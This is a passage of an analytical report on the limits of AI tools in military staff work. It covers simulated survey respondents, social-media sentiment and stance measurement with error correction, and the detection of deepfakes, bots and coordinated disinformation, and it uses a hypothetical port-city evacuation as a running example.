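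Research teams led by the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory then studied these worlds without seeing the rules, though they could request data and run experiments. In each of three rounds, they had to map what caused what, predict outcomes, and prescribe actions to achieve a set goal. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores.

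| Test | What the score measures | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Share of the true variables found | 6–62% |
| Explain | Share of the true causal links found | 0–27% |
| Explain | Share of the proposed causal links that were true | 0–43% |
| Predict | Share of predictions within an acceptable range | 4–75% |
| Prescribe | Share of prescriptions within an acceptable range | 25–100% |

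Only one of the 18 prediction scores was above 50 per cent, and the median was 25 per cent. The geopolitical world, perhaps the most relevant to a headquarters, has no prediction or prescription scores because of a fault in the simulation results.

The teams did better at prescribing, with a median of 67 per cent. In the second round of the urban-life world, only 4 per cent of the Johns Hopkins team's predictions were acceptable, but all of its prescriptions were. The two tests measured different things, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, it may be easier to move an outcome in the right direction than to predict it precisely. The port city's staff can be fairly sure that opening a second street to the docks makes a clash less likely, even if they cannot tell whether the chance of one is 17 or 41 per cent.

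The researchers blamed a shortage of data for their results, and the organisers gave them much more in later rounds. Naugle and colleagues found no evidence that the extra data improved performance. A third team analysed four of the worlds with both partial and complete data. With the complete data, it did at least as well on two, did worse on one, and had mixed results on the fourth. These comparisons are weak because there were few teams and the worlds changed between rounds, but they give a headquarters little reason to expect that collecting more posts would fix a poor model of its city.

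The simulated worlds were much simpler than any real society, and the researchers could run experiments in them that no city would allow. Low scores under these favourable conditions suggest that harder cases would go badly too. However, the teams lacked the years of local knowledge that an officer who has lived in a region can draw on, and they worked before today's language models existed.

### Simulated respondents and real surveys

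Early results for silicon sampling were encouraging. Wang cites a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 reproduced patterns in American political surveys, and a 2026 study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Military users mostly care about other countries, where the evidence is less favourable.

Wang compared answers from two small open models with the European Social Survey, using 42 questions and 685 people from each of 30 countries. The table gives results for the better model. A correlation of 1 means that simulated and real answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

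| | Language model | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between countries (median correlation) | 0.44 | 0.55, from averaging neighbouring countries |
| Typical error in a country's average, as a share of the scale | 18% | 6%, from averaging neighbouring countries |
| Differences between people in one country (median correlation) | 0.03 | 0.21, from five demographic facts |

Nearly all of the model's success came from the country's name. Adding it to a person's age and sex raised the median correlation between countries from about zero to 0.52, while further personal details brought no consistent gain. Across the 42 questions, the correlation between simulated and real averages ranged from 0.69 for Bulgaria to 0.91 for Finland. The simulated averages were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria.

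The model also ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. On most of these, a higher number meant less of something, and the prompt gave the numbers without their meanings. Labeling the ends of the scale in words corrected most of the reversals. A military analyst who left out those labels could tell a commander that the most trusting region was the least trusting.

Larger models have a different fault: they often mispredict individuals' answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on a US survey and on the World Values Survey in 63 countries. It compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic profile. On the US questions, the best models roughly tied with the table. On the world survey, they gave the right answer for 17 to 25 per cent of people, against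 39 per cent for the table. Most of the models came much closer to the real figures when asked for the spread of opinion in a whole group.

The models also stereotyped people by group. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers. On one question about whether government or individuals should provide for people, real respondents' answers differed by less than 5 percentage points across levels of education, while simulated answers differed by 74. The more capable Claude model exaggerated group differences more than the smaller one.

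Chen and colleagues then asked which group held a given attitude most strongly, as a planner choosing an audience for a message might. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50 per cent of the US cases and 72 per cent of the world cases. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the study simulated only about 100 people per question and compared them with the full surveys. Surveying only 100 real people would also give the wrong group fairly often. But chance cannot explain errors as large as the one about banks.

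A 2025 study by Boelaert and colleagues, cited by Wang, found the opposite fault, with models giving nearly the same answers whichever social group they were told to imitate. A staff therefore cannot correct a simulated population just by shrinking the differences between groups. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, but Chen and colleagues' results give no reason to assume they will.

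Real data about the people being simulated improve these models a great deal. Wang reports that simulated people built from interviews or survey answers matched their human counterparts' answers 82 to 86 per cent as consistently as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* describes training models on national survey results, which reduces error even for countries outside the training data. Both methods depend on surveying people first, and a large enough survey makes the simulation unnecessary. In a Korean test reported in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), estimates from real answers alone became more accurate than the simulated panel once there were 250 to 1,730 answers, depending on the method. If the port city's staff can telephone a few hundred residents,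 they may not need a simulated population, although frightened people may not answer a foreign force honestly.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which presents a survey simulator, warns that the simulator's output must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. The warning applies to decisions such as whether to order a city's evacuation.

### Why these models are hard to validate

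All of these tests checked results against a real survey or a set of written rules. Analysts can rarely check a model of how a city will respond to a military action this directly, because few past cases closely resemble the present one. Survey answers are a poor substitute, because people who say they would stay at home may run for the docks when shelling starts.

Good records of the past would not fully solve this, because several models can fit the same record, as the three crowd assumptions do. The National Academies' *Sensemaking*, written for US intelligence agencies, gives China as an example. Economic performance, social cohesion, migration, party leadership and environmental damage all affect one another there, so analysts cannot be certain they understand the causes of even past events.

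Acting on a forecast can also change the society that the model describes. Suppose the model gives a 41 per cent chance of a clash, the staff open a second street, and the evacuation is calm. This outcome does not show whether the warning prevented a clash or there was never a danger. An opposing force that learns of the plan can also spread rumours at the docks, a problem no earlier crowd faced.

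Developers may therefore validate what they can measure instead of what the commander needs to know. Volkova judged simulated responses by how closely they resembled real posts about the war in Ukraine on Telegram, X and VK. This is a sensible test of whether the simulated people sound like the real ones, but not of whether they would react the same way to a blockade. A simulated resident could write a convincing post and still make the wrong choice about the docks.

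### Prediction and exploration

A model can be useful without predicting anything. A predictive model gives an estimate that its users intend to rely on, such as a 30 per cent chance of a clash. An exploratory model shows what would follow if certain assumptions were true. The crowd model is a weak predictor because nobody knows how many residents would copy their neighbours, but it is quite informative as an exploratory model. It shows that the choice of route depends on this copying, so the staff should find out about it.

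The two uses are easy to confuse. If 300 of 1,000 variants end in a clash, the chance of a clash is 30 per cent only if the variants represent the real possibilities in the right proportions. A modeller who adds 500 variants with heavy copying will raise the share of clashes without learning anything about the city. The single figure of 30 per cent had a similar weakness, because it treated every crowd size from 2,000 to 6,000 as equally likely.

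Exploratory models are well suited to training. In October 2026, NATO teams from 13 countries practised on an AI-simulated society built in Latvia, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026). In the exercise, SYNESIS 2026, the teams responded to events such as sabotage and disinformation and saw whether the simulated public kept its confidence in them. For training, it matters more that the simulated public is plausible and varied than that it is accurate. But officers may learn which messages calm the simulated public and expect the same messages to work in a real city.

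### How much of the work to automate

The subtasks of population modelling suit different levels of automation.

| Subtask | Suitable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Report | Software can collect maps, ship capacities and old surveys, provided that it lists what it left out |
| Choosing assumptions | Propose | Software can suggest that people copy their neighbours, but someone who knows the city should judge whether they would |
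| Running variants | Independent | A useless run does no harm, and analysts can inspect the log whenever they like |
| Interpreting results | Propose | Software can identify which assumption affects the result most, but it cannot tell whether the model resembles the city |
| Recommending action | Manual | No population model yet has a record that would justify choosing a route on its advice |

Software can safely run variants at the independent level only if people set the limits. If it can also decide that copying is not worth testing, it is choosing the assumptions itself, and people may not notice.

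There is a good case for automating more than this. An analyst who believes that the city is calm may test only the model in which everyone decides alone. Software can test all three versions, and thousands of others, before the analyst has finished one. Simulation is also cheap. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) puts the cost of simulating a survey of 2,012 people in Singapore at about $300 or $600, depending on the method. Teams of experts earned the low scores in Ground Truth, so those scores do not show that people should do this work alone.

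More runs reduce only random error. A hundred runs of the basic crowd model would give 30 per cent with a margin of about 9 points either way, and 10,000 runs would narrow the margin to less than 1 point. The true figure may still be 41 per cent if residents copy their neighbours, even though the second result looks much more trustworthy. Asking a language model to suggest the assumptions will widen the range somewhat, but its suggestions may include the same stereotypes that distort its simulated respondents.

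When the staff run thousands of variants of a model, an officer who already prefers the sea route can also find plenty of results in which it works. Before anyone runs the model, the staff can guard against this by writing down which results would make them change the plan.

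## Measuring public sentiment

A population model may require an estimate of how many residents trust the authorities. A headquarters can rarely survey a city under fire, so it may use software that estimates how people feel from what they post online. Such software can now label a single post about as consistently as a careful person can, but it is much less reliable for measuring what a population thinks.

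### What armed forces want from it

Public affairs officers use sentiment tools to follow how people react to events. During Hurricane Helene in 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps displayed social media sentiment in Maven, using data from the AI platform Sprinklr. *SETAF-AF public affairs experiment with emerging technology to shape the information environment* (Chase, 2025) reports that this gave commanders critical insights within minutes, but does not include an error rate.

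In June 2026 the Army announced a contract for a similar service for US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America. The 410th Contracting Support Brigade's *Award for AI-Enhanced News Monitoring Services for US Southern Command* (2026) describes a platform that processes broadcast news and social media and generates sentiment analysis and recommendations. The contract runs for five years if all its options are exercised.

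Special operations forces also want sentiment data for influence campaigns. In *Market Research for Training Technologies Supporting Information Advantage* (2026), U.S. Special Operations Command invited companies to present tools that combine public posts in several languages to identify a population's attitudes and psychological vulnerabilities. The command also asked for dashboards that measure whether a campaign has changed people's views or behaviour. It calls this cognitive battle damage assessment, a term adapted from the checks a force makes after a strike. The notice was issued as market research for training and was not a purchase.

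An older, nearly $1 billion contract with the company Peraton covered planning, producing and assessing influence messages for four combatant commands. *Pentagon Invests in Sentiment Analysis Tools But How Useful Will They Be?* asks whether such tools can make up for a force's lack of language skills and cultural knowledge or would only hide that lack.

### From posts to a trend line

*A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (Li, 2026) describes the usual steps. An analyst chooses platforms, search terms, dates and languages. Software collects the matching posts, discards irrelevant ones and labels the rest, often as positive, neutral or negative. It then links the posts to places and adds up the labels for each place and day.

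The simplest labelling programs add up scores for individual words, so they easily mislabel posts that use slang or sarcasm. Others learn from posts that people have labelled. A language model can follow a codebook, which is written instructions that define each label and explain how to treat difficult cases.

Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025), in *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, reduce the labels to one number:

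score = (positive posts − negative posts) / all posts

The score runs from −1 to +1, and plotting it daily gives a trend line. A day with 400 positive and 600 negative posts scores −0.2, and so does a day with 200 negative and 800 neutral posts. The same score can come from a divided city or a mostly indifferent one, so the display should also show the number of positive, negative and neutral posts.

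Choices made before labelling also affect the line. A search for "evacuation" misses residents who write only about "the boats". Li also warns that reposts can distort estimates of how common a view is. If 300 people repost one angry message, counting all 301 copies may show how far it spread but is a poor guide to how many people are angry.

To check a classifier, people label a sample of posts and compare their labels with the software's. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, two people with engineering backgrounds agreed on rules and then labelled 300 posts. The researchers used those labels to pick the best model, which labelled the rest. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends measuring errors separately for each label instead of relying on average accuracy. If only 5 per cent of posts are hostile, a tool that never labels anything hostile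 is 95 per cent accurate but misses every hostile post.

### Tone, position and opinion

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) explains that stance is the position the text's author takes on a particular issue. Invented posts from the port city show how the two can differ.

| Post | Tone | Stance on leaving by sea |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm terrified. Please send the ships tonight." | Negative | For |
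| "So proud of everyone who is staying at home." | Positive | Against |
| "Thank God for the ships, but the docks are a death trap." | Mixed | For the ships, against the docks |

A sentiment feed would count the terrified resident's post against the sea plan, although the resident wants the plan to go ahead. A staff that wants to know whether people support an evacuation should measure stance, preferably on each part of the plan.

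How a post's stance is classified still depends on the codebook. In the data centre study, a post reporting that a town had rejected a data centre counted as opposing data centres. That rule is defensible, but people also share such news without taking a side.

Neither measure is the same as public opinion, which includes the views of residents who post nothing. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) notes that a stance is generally a public statement, while an attitude is a private evaluation. For example, a resident may praise the soldiers online but be afraid of them.

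### How well language models label text

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three people apply the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and models (all but the oldest model) |
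|---|---|---|
| Seven studies where people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies where people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they did much better than 165 online workers. Models also tended to disagree about the same texts that divided people. The three people agreed slightly less than chance would predict on whether a text used emotive rhetoric. On another task, a clearer codebook raised agreement among people from 0.27 to 0.64 and helped most of the recent models too, so a headquarters may gain more from defining "hostile" carefully than from buying a better model.

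The comparison somewhat favours the models. The three people were the researchers, who had not trained or practised together on the task, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. People and models can also agree on the same misreading.

Irony is a particular problem for sentiment tools, because a comment like "Wonderful, more soldiers" may mean the opposite. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026) found that asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to reason step by step improved its irony detection by up to 46 per cent, while GPT-4o mini did better when given a few examples. Both models are old and small, and current ones probably need less help, but military staff should still include local jokes in their tests.

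### Dialects and less-resourced languages

Models sometimes classify text in other languages as accurately as English text, or more accurately. Mabokela and colleagues found that GPT-4 mislabelled 8.6 per cent of English posts from South Africa, compared with 7.0 per cent of those in Sepedi and 7.3 per cent in Setswana. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted Swahili and Zulu texts by topic about as well as English ones but did worst in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. Models tended to do better in languages with more text online. Both studies tested models that are now old, so their rankings are more useful than their exact scores.

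A model's average accuracy can hide large differences between dialects. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026) found that the model Jev was on average only 0.35 percentage points less accurate in dialect than in standard Arabic on one task, but the gap varied substantially between dialects. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection, most models did worst on Egyptian Arabic. They mislabelled Egyptian comments more often than Saudi or Moroccan ones even when human labellers had agreed on the comments to the same degree.

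Direct tests of sentiment analysis in Arabic dialects use easier text than a city's social media posts. The best system in *AHaSIS* (2025), a competition using hotel reviews in Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no errors. The organisers had the reviews translated from standard Arabic, and spontaneous posts probably contain more slang.

Sentiment classifiers sometimes mistake positive text for negative, or the reverse. In *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested four small classifiers on 7,350 sentences, each in both Bengali and English. The classifiers gave the two versions opposite labels in 3.6 to 28.7 per cent of cases. One model built for Indian languages was much less consistent with formal Bengali than with everyday Bengali, so a tool could misread official statements even if it handles chat well.

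Translating posts first is one option. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) reports that GPT-5 labelled Luxembourgish news comments best after researchers had translated them into English. Translation may not work for a dialect that the translation software also handles badly.

### How the choice of model can change the conclusion

Two models with similar accuracy can support opposite findings. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) repeated a study of Russian state television, which had found that news reports tended to credit Russian officials for good economic news. The finding held when some models did the labelling, but with others, officials appeared more likely to be blamed for bad news.

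To explain how this happens, Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeller that was 85 per cent accurate and made random mistakes produced an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were about 94 per cent accurate produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, because each missed cases mainly in one group of patients. In the port city, a tool that misses hostile posts mainly in one district's dialect could similarly make that district look the friendliest.

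In *Large Language Model Hacking*, the largest test of this problem, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 claims, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing than another's. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 per cent of the time, most often by missing a real difference. A model's accuracy explained only a small part of this risk, so much of it may remain with newer models, even though they should label better. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance, so small movements in a trend line deserve the least trust.

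Baumann and colleagues also showed that by deliberately choosing among the models and a few versions of each prompt, they could produce a false difference for 94 per cent of the claims where no real difference existed. This is a serious problem for cognitive battle damage assessment, because a unit that grades its own campaign could keep trying models until it got a result that showed success. The unit should commit to a model, prompt and codebook before the campaign begins.

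Prompt wording alone can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting questions by type, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 per cent across them. Taking a majority vote across ten prompts made the results much steadier and somewhat more accurate.

Voting across models can also reduce errors. When Mabokela and colleagues combined five models, the error rate fell to 0.5 per cent. A vote can work that well only if the models' mistakes are almost unrelated, which is hard to count on when the same texts are difficult for all of them. If all five misclassify texts in a dialect, the combined result will also be wrong.

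### Correcting for measurement error

Suppose that *p* is the true share of hostile posts. The share that a tool reports, *q*, is

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The port city's tool has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and 20 per cent of posts are hostile. Of 1,000 posts, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 hostile ones and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so it reports that 24 per cent are hostile.

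Then fighting reaches a district where people write in another dialect, and most of the talk is now in the new dialect. The tool's sensitivity in that dialect is only 50 per cent.

| | Truly hostile | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 80% | 90% | 24% |
| After | 20% | 50% | 90% | 18% |

The trend line falls by a quarter even though nobody has changed their mind. The warning tool uses the feed as an input, so it would lower its estimate of unrest just as the fighting spread.

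Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the new sensitivity, this gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.9 − 1), or 20 per cent, which is the true figure. With the old sensitivity, it gives 11 per cent, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 18 per cent. The correction therefore requires people to label a sample of current posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that a convenience sample can give the wrong error rates, as would happen if officers labelled only the posts in a dialect they could read.

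Researchers have used similar corrections on real records. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to estimate what share of 2,977 British police logs contained signs that someone was vulnerable. People checked some of the model's labels and found that it flagged vulnerability too often. Correcting for this lowered the estimates for all four kinds of vulnerability.

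When something is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as with the detector that searched for missile launchers. A tool that works well for measuring general hostility may therefore be useless for counting threats of violence, which are rarer.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found that the correction also makes estimates less precise. Suppose the port city's analysts label 400 random posts after the change of dialect, and 80 are hostile. Using those labels only to correct the tool gives an estimate of 20 per cent, plus or minus about 9 points, while counting the hostile posts in the sample gives the same estimate, plus or minus about 4 points. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that a small set of human labels alone often protected best against false positives.

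If a staff needs only one figure for the whole city, it may not need the tool. The tool is more useful for following many districts hour by hour between human checks, provided its error rates stay stable.

Some posts have no clearly correct label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting all the ambiguous texts one way and then the other. If 15 per cent of posts are clearly hostile and 10 per cent are ambiguous, the hostile share lies between 15 and 25 per cent. A reported rise from 18 to 22 per cent could then result from a change in how the software treats ambiguous posts.

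### Who posts and who stays silent

Even if every post were labelled correctly, the posts would not be representative of the city. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 residents distrust the force. Critics fear reprisals, so only 10 per cent of them post, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. That makes 40 critics among the 160 residents who post, or 25 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent. If arrests then frighten half of those 40 critics into silence, the share falls to 14 per cent, and the city appears friendlier because people are more afraid to post criticism.

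Human labelling cannot reveal this error, since every label is correct. Adjusting for age or district won't remove it either if people stay silent because of the opinion being measured. Analysts can follow the same accounts over time to see whether critics changed their tone or stopped posting. They can also compare the feed with evidence that doesn't depend on posting, such as telephone interviews or residents' visits to the force's aid stations.

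It is also hard to tell where posts come from. Li notes that few include coordinates and that a user's profile may give only a general location. Someone who left the port city ten years ago may still list it as home and post about it every day.

Automated accounts can distort the result in either direction. If each of the 160 residents posts once, 100 hostile automated posts would raise the hostile share from 25 to 54 per cent. U.S. Special Operations Command asked vendors how their tools distinguish human sentiment from bot-driven narratives. But coordinated fake accounts can be hard to identify, and removing suspected accounts creates another sampling error if some belong to real people. This is how the port city's feed lost the residents' warnings about the docks.

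### Where people need to check

The work suits different levels of automation.

| Subtask | Suitable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling posts | Independent | One wrong label barely changes an average, and people can measure the error rate from a sample |
| Aggregating labels | Report | Software can calculate the trend, provided that it shows the number of posts and accounts, the mix of languages and what it left out |
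| Interpreting the trend | Propose | Software can suggest explanations, but an analyst has to check whether opinion changed or only the posts did |
| Acting on it | Manual for orders to residents, propose for routine replies | A press officer can easily correct a draft statement, but a trend line cannot show whether an evacuation is safe |

Labelling can run with little supervision because nobody acts on a single label. A claim about the population depends on the error rates and on who is posting, and both can change quickly. The staff should therefore label a new random sample of posts at regular intervals, and whenever the language, topic or platform changes or a supplier replaces the model. After a replacement, they should also run the old and new models on the same posts to avoid mistaking an effect of the new software for a shift in public sentiment.

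Labels need much closer review if a unit uses them to single out individuals. Before the change of dialect, the port city's tool flagged 240 posts in every 1,000, and 80 of those were not hostile. That error rate is tolerable in a corrected average, but a patrol that questioned people over their flagged posts would be wrong about one post in three.

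## Detecting and attributing disinformation

Labelling a post as disinformation is more serious than labelling it as angry, because it means accusing someone of trying to deceive. In the port city, the label also removed posts from the sentiment feed, so wrongly accusing residents distorted the commander's estimate of local sentiment. Software is good at finding suspicious material, but the evidence needed to justify an accusation usually lies outside the post.

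### What counts as disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is also false, but the person sharing it believes it. A hostile force can also spread true material because it is damaging. These invented posts from the port city show the differences.

| Post | Who posts it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "The ships are mined." (false) | An enemy officer who knows it is false | Disinformation |
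| "The ships are mined." (false) | A frightened resident who believes it | Misinformation |
| A genuine photograph of a collapsed pier | An enemy officer | True but hostile messaging |
| "The docks are unsafe." (true) | A resident | An accurate warning |
| "Nobody here wants these foreigners." | An enemy officer posing as a resident | An opinion from a false speaker |

Two of the posts use the same words, so a program that reads only text cannot tell the lie from the honest mistake. The last post may contain no checkable falsehood, because the deception is about who is speaking. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a real case in which accounts that probably originated in China posed as Americans and criticised data centres, as many real Americans do.

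### Five tasks

Countering disinformation involves five tasks, which need different evidence.

| Task | What software can do | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Finding false claims | Pick out checkable statements, search for evidence and compare the two | A reliable, current record of the fact |
| Detecting synthetic media | Look for traces that AI generators leave in images, video or sound | The unaltered original, or records of how someone made the fake |
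| Finding coordinated accounts | Look for accounts that share links, wording or timing more than chance would explain | Signs of common control, such as shared logins or payments |
| Attributing a campaign to an actor | Collect clues about language, location, working hours and earlier campaigns | Several independent clues that other actors would struggle to fake |
| Choosing a response | List options and draft corrections | None, because this is a judgement about benefit and harm |

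Checking claims, detecting synthetic images and finding coordinated posts are separate tasks, and success at one doesn't resolve the others. An honest resident may make a false claim, a synthetic image may illustrate a true story, and a charity's volunteers may openly coordinate their posts.

A language model can do much of the checking when good written evidence about a claim exists, but less evidence is available when something has just happened. Suppose the port city's model searches for information about the docks and finds only last year's inspection report, in which inspectors rated them safe. It could then mark the residents' warnings as false. A photograph taken that morning would show whether the residents were right. The tool should therefore display the date of its evidence and be able to return "no current evidence".

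### Synthetic media in the laboratory and in use

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered, often to show a real person doing something they never did. Detectors learn from collections of real and fake media. They do very well on collections that researchers have built, but much worse on fakes that people have circulated.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, report that detectors with 99 per cent accuracy on a standard laboratory dataset fell to 68.2 per cent on real-world deepfakes. They attribute the drop partly to outdated data, since 82 per cent of existing datasets rely on forgery techniques more than three years old. Ordinary editing, such as adding subtitles, stickers and skin-smoothing filters, also hides the traces a detector needs, as do the viewers' comments that some platforms run across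 the picture. The eight detectors in the study date from 2016 to 2024, so newer ones may do better. But Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, found that even compressing an image can significantly weaken a detector, and almost every platform compresses what users upload.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected media in 52 languages that journalists, fact-checkers and other users had flagged as suspicious. They measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without retraining, the best open-source detector reached an AUC of 0.58. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Another benchmark, *VendorBench-100* (2026),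 notes that these results were well below the accuracy vendors advertise.

Chandra and colleagues' collection is harder to classify than an ordinary day's posts because users often submitted items to the platform when they couldn't tell real from fake. Poor tuning also explained part of the gap. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of one simple open-source method and reached 81 per cent accuracy on the same benchmark, compared with 82 per cent for the leading commercial detector.

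Human forensic analysts still did better than any of the software. When a lead analyst rechecked a sample of the team's labels, he or she disagreed with fewer than one in ten. But the analysts had an advantage because, besides judging appearance, they traced pictures to their sources with reverse image searches and compared short clips with full-length recordings. An officer with a suspicious video can do the same, and the original recording is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. Tracing the source can also expose a genuine photograph from another war with a false caption, which no deepfake detector can catch.

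### Bots and coordinated accounts

Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, became the most popular way for researchers to find bots (accounts run by software) on Twitter, and the subject of a long dispute about false positives. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Botometer once classed 47 per cent of the members of the US Congress as bots. By May 2019 the figure had fallen to 0.4 per cent, but the paper argues that the problem persisted for other users. Botometer also classed 36 per cent of the known bots in one set, and 60.7 per cent in another, as human.

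Yang, Varol and colleagues, who developed the bot-detection tool Botometer, report in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) that users can fundamentally misunderstand its scores, and that developers have to keep retraining it because bots keep changing. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) summarises work by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser, who warn that even a cautious cut-off score can class many people as bots.

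Such scores have appeared in court papers. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) recounts that during the 2022 dispute over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, Musk's lawyers used Botometer to claim that 33 per cent of "visible accounts" were false or spam. Twitter's estimate, for a differently defined group of accounts, was under 5 per cent.

The critics have the stronger case that a bot score is not proof about any one account, and the developers' own warnings about misreading scores support them. Bots are also the wrong thing for a headquarters to look for, because many are harmless and a disinformation campaign can instead use paid people posting from a script.

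Searching for coordination is more promising. Suppose 10,000 links are circulating in the port city and two accounts each share 20 of them at random. On average they would have 0.04 links in common, so a pair with 12 in common is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The same operator may control both accounts, but two neighbours who repost everything from the same aid group would look just as suspicious, and so would hundreds of residents passing on the same warning about the docks.

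Shared logins or devices would help separate these cases, but outsiders can't see them. *Technology-Enabled Disinformation* (2018) points out that platforms have the best view of how accounts behave, and that researchers often lack reliable examples to train on.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a hostile campaign runs 5,000 of a network's 1,000,000 accounts. A detector catches 90 per cent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 4,500 campaign accounts and 19,900 innocent ones, so only about 18 per cent of its flags are correct.

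The staff can add a different kind of check, based on location, because many of the campaign's accounts claim to belong to residents. Suppose the platform agrees to identify which flagged accounts connect from elsewhere, and that this check catches 80 per cent of coordinated accounts and wrongly catches 5 per cent of the rest. The staff then accuse only accounts that fail both checks.

| Method | Coordinated accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
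|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| Detector and location check, unrelated errors | 3,600 | 995 | 78% |
| Detector and location check, overlapping errors | 3,600 | 9,950 | 27% |

The improvement to 78 per cent depends on the two methods making unrelated mistakes. But both methods wrongly flag people who fled the port city years ago. The detector flags them because they post about the city constantly and share the same links, and they fail the location check because they live abroad. If half of the innocent accounts that the detector flags belong to such people, the share of correct flags rises only to 27 per cent.

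Combining the methods also lets more coordinated accounts escape, 1,400 instead of 500, but it leaves staff far less to review. At five minutes an account, checking the detector's 24,400 flags would take about 2,030 hours, while checking the 4,595 that remain after an independent location check would take about 380. Those 4,595 would still include 995 innocent people.

### SemaFor and INCAS

DARPA has funded two large programmes on these tasks. In a 2021 announcement, it presented one of them, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), as a way to give analysts automated tools against manipulated media. Many detectors look for statistical traces in pixels, but SemaFor's teams also looked for errors of meaning, such as a generated face with mismatched earrings or a caption that doesn't fit its photograph.

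DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* describes algorithms for detecting manipulation, inferring which organisation or person an item came from, and reasoning about whether it was made maliciously. Kitware, SRI International, Purdue University and the University of California, Berkeley led the teams that developed them, and Lockheed Martin led work on a prototype, according to Edwards (2021), in *DARPA Names Research Teams to Develop Manipulated Media Detection Tools*. Inferring malice is the most ambitious of these tasks, because a satirist and a propagandist can use the same generator to make the same picture.

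In 2024 DARPA opened a catalogue of open-source tools from its SemaFor programme and began AI FORCE, a public competition to detect AI-generated images. DARPA's *Furthering Deepfake Defenses* describes the agreement under which the Digital Safety Research Institute, a product-testing body, took over the competition. *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, in Biometric Update, reports that the company Aptima won a contract in 2025 to turn the research into commercial products. Others therefore wanted to develop the programme's tools further, but their interest is a poor measure of how much the tools help an analyst facing a live disinformation campaign.

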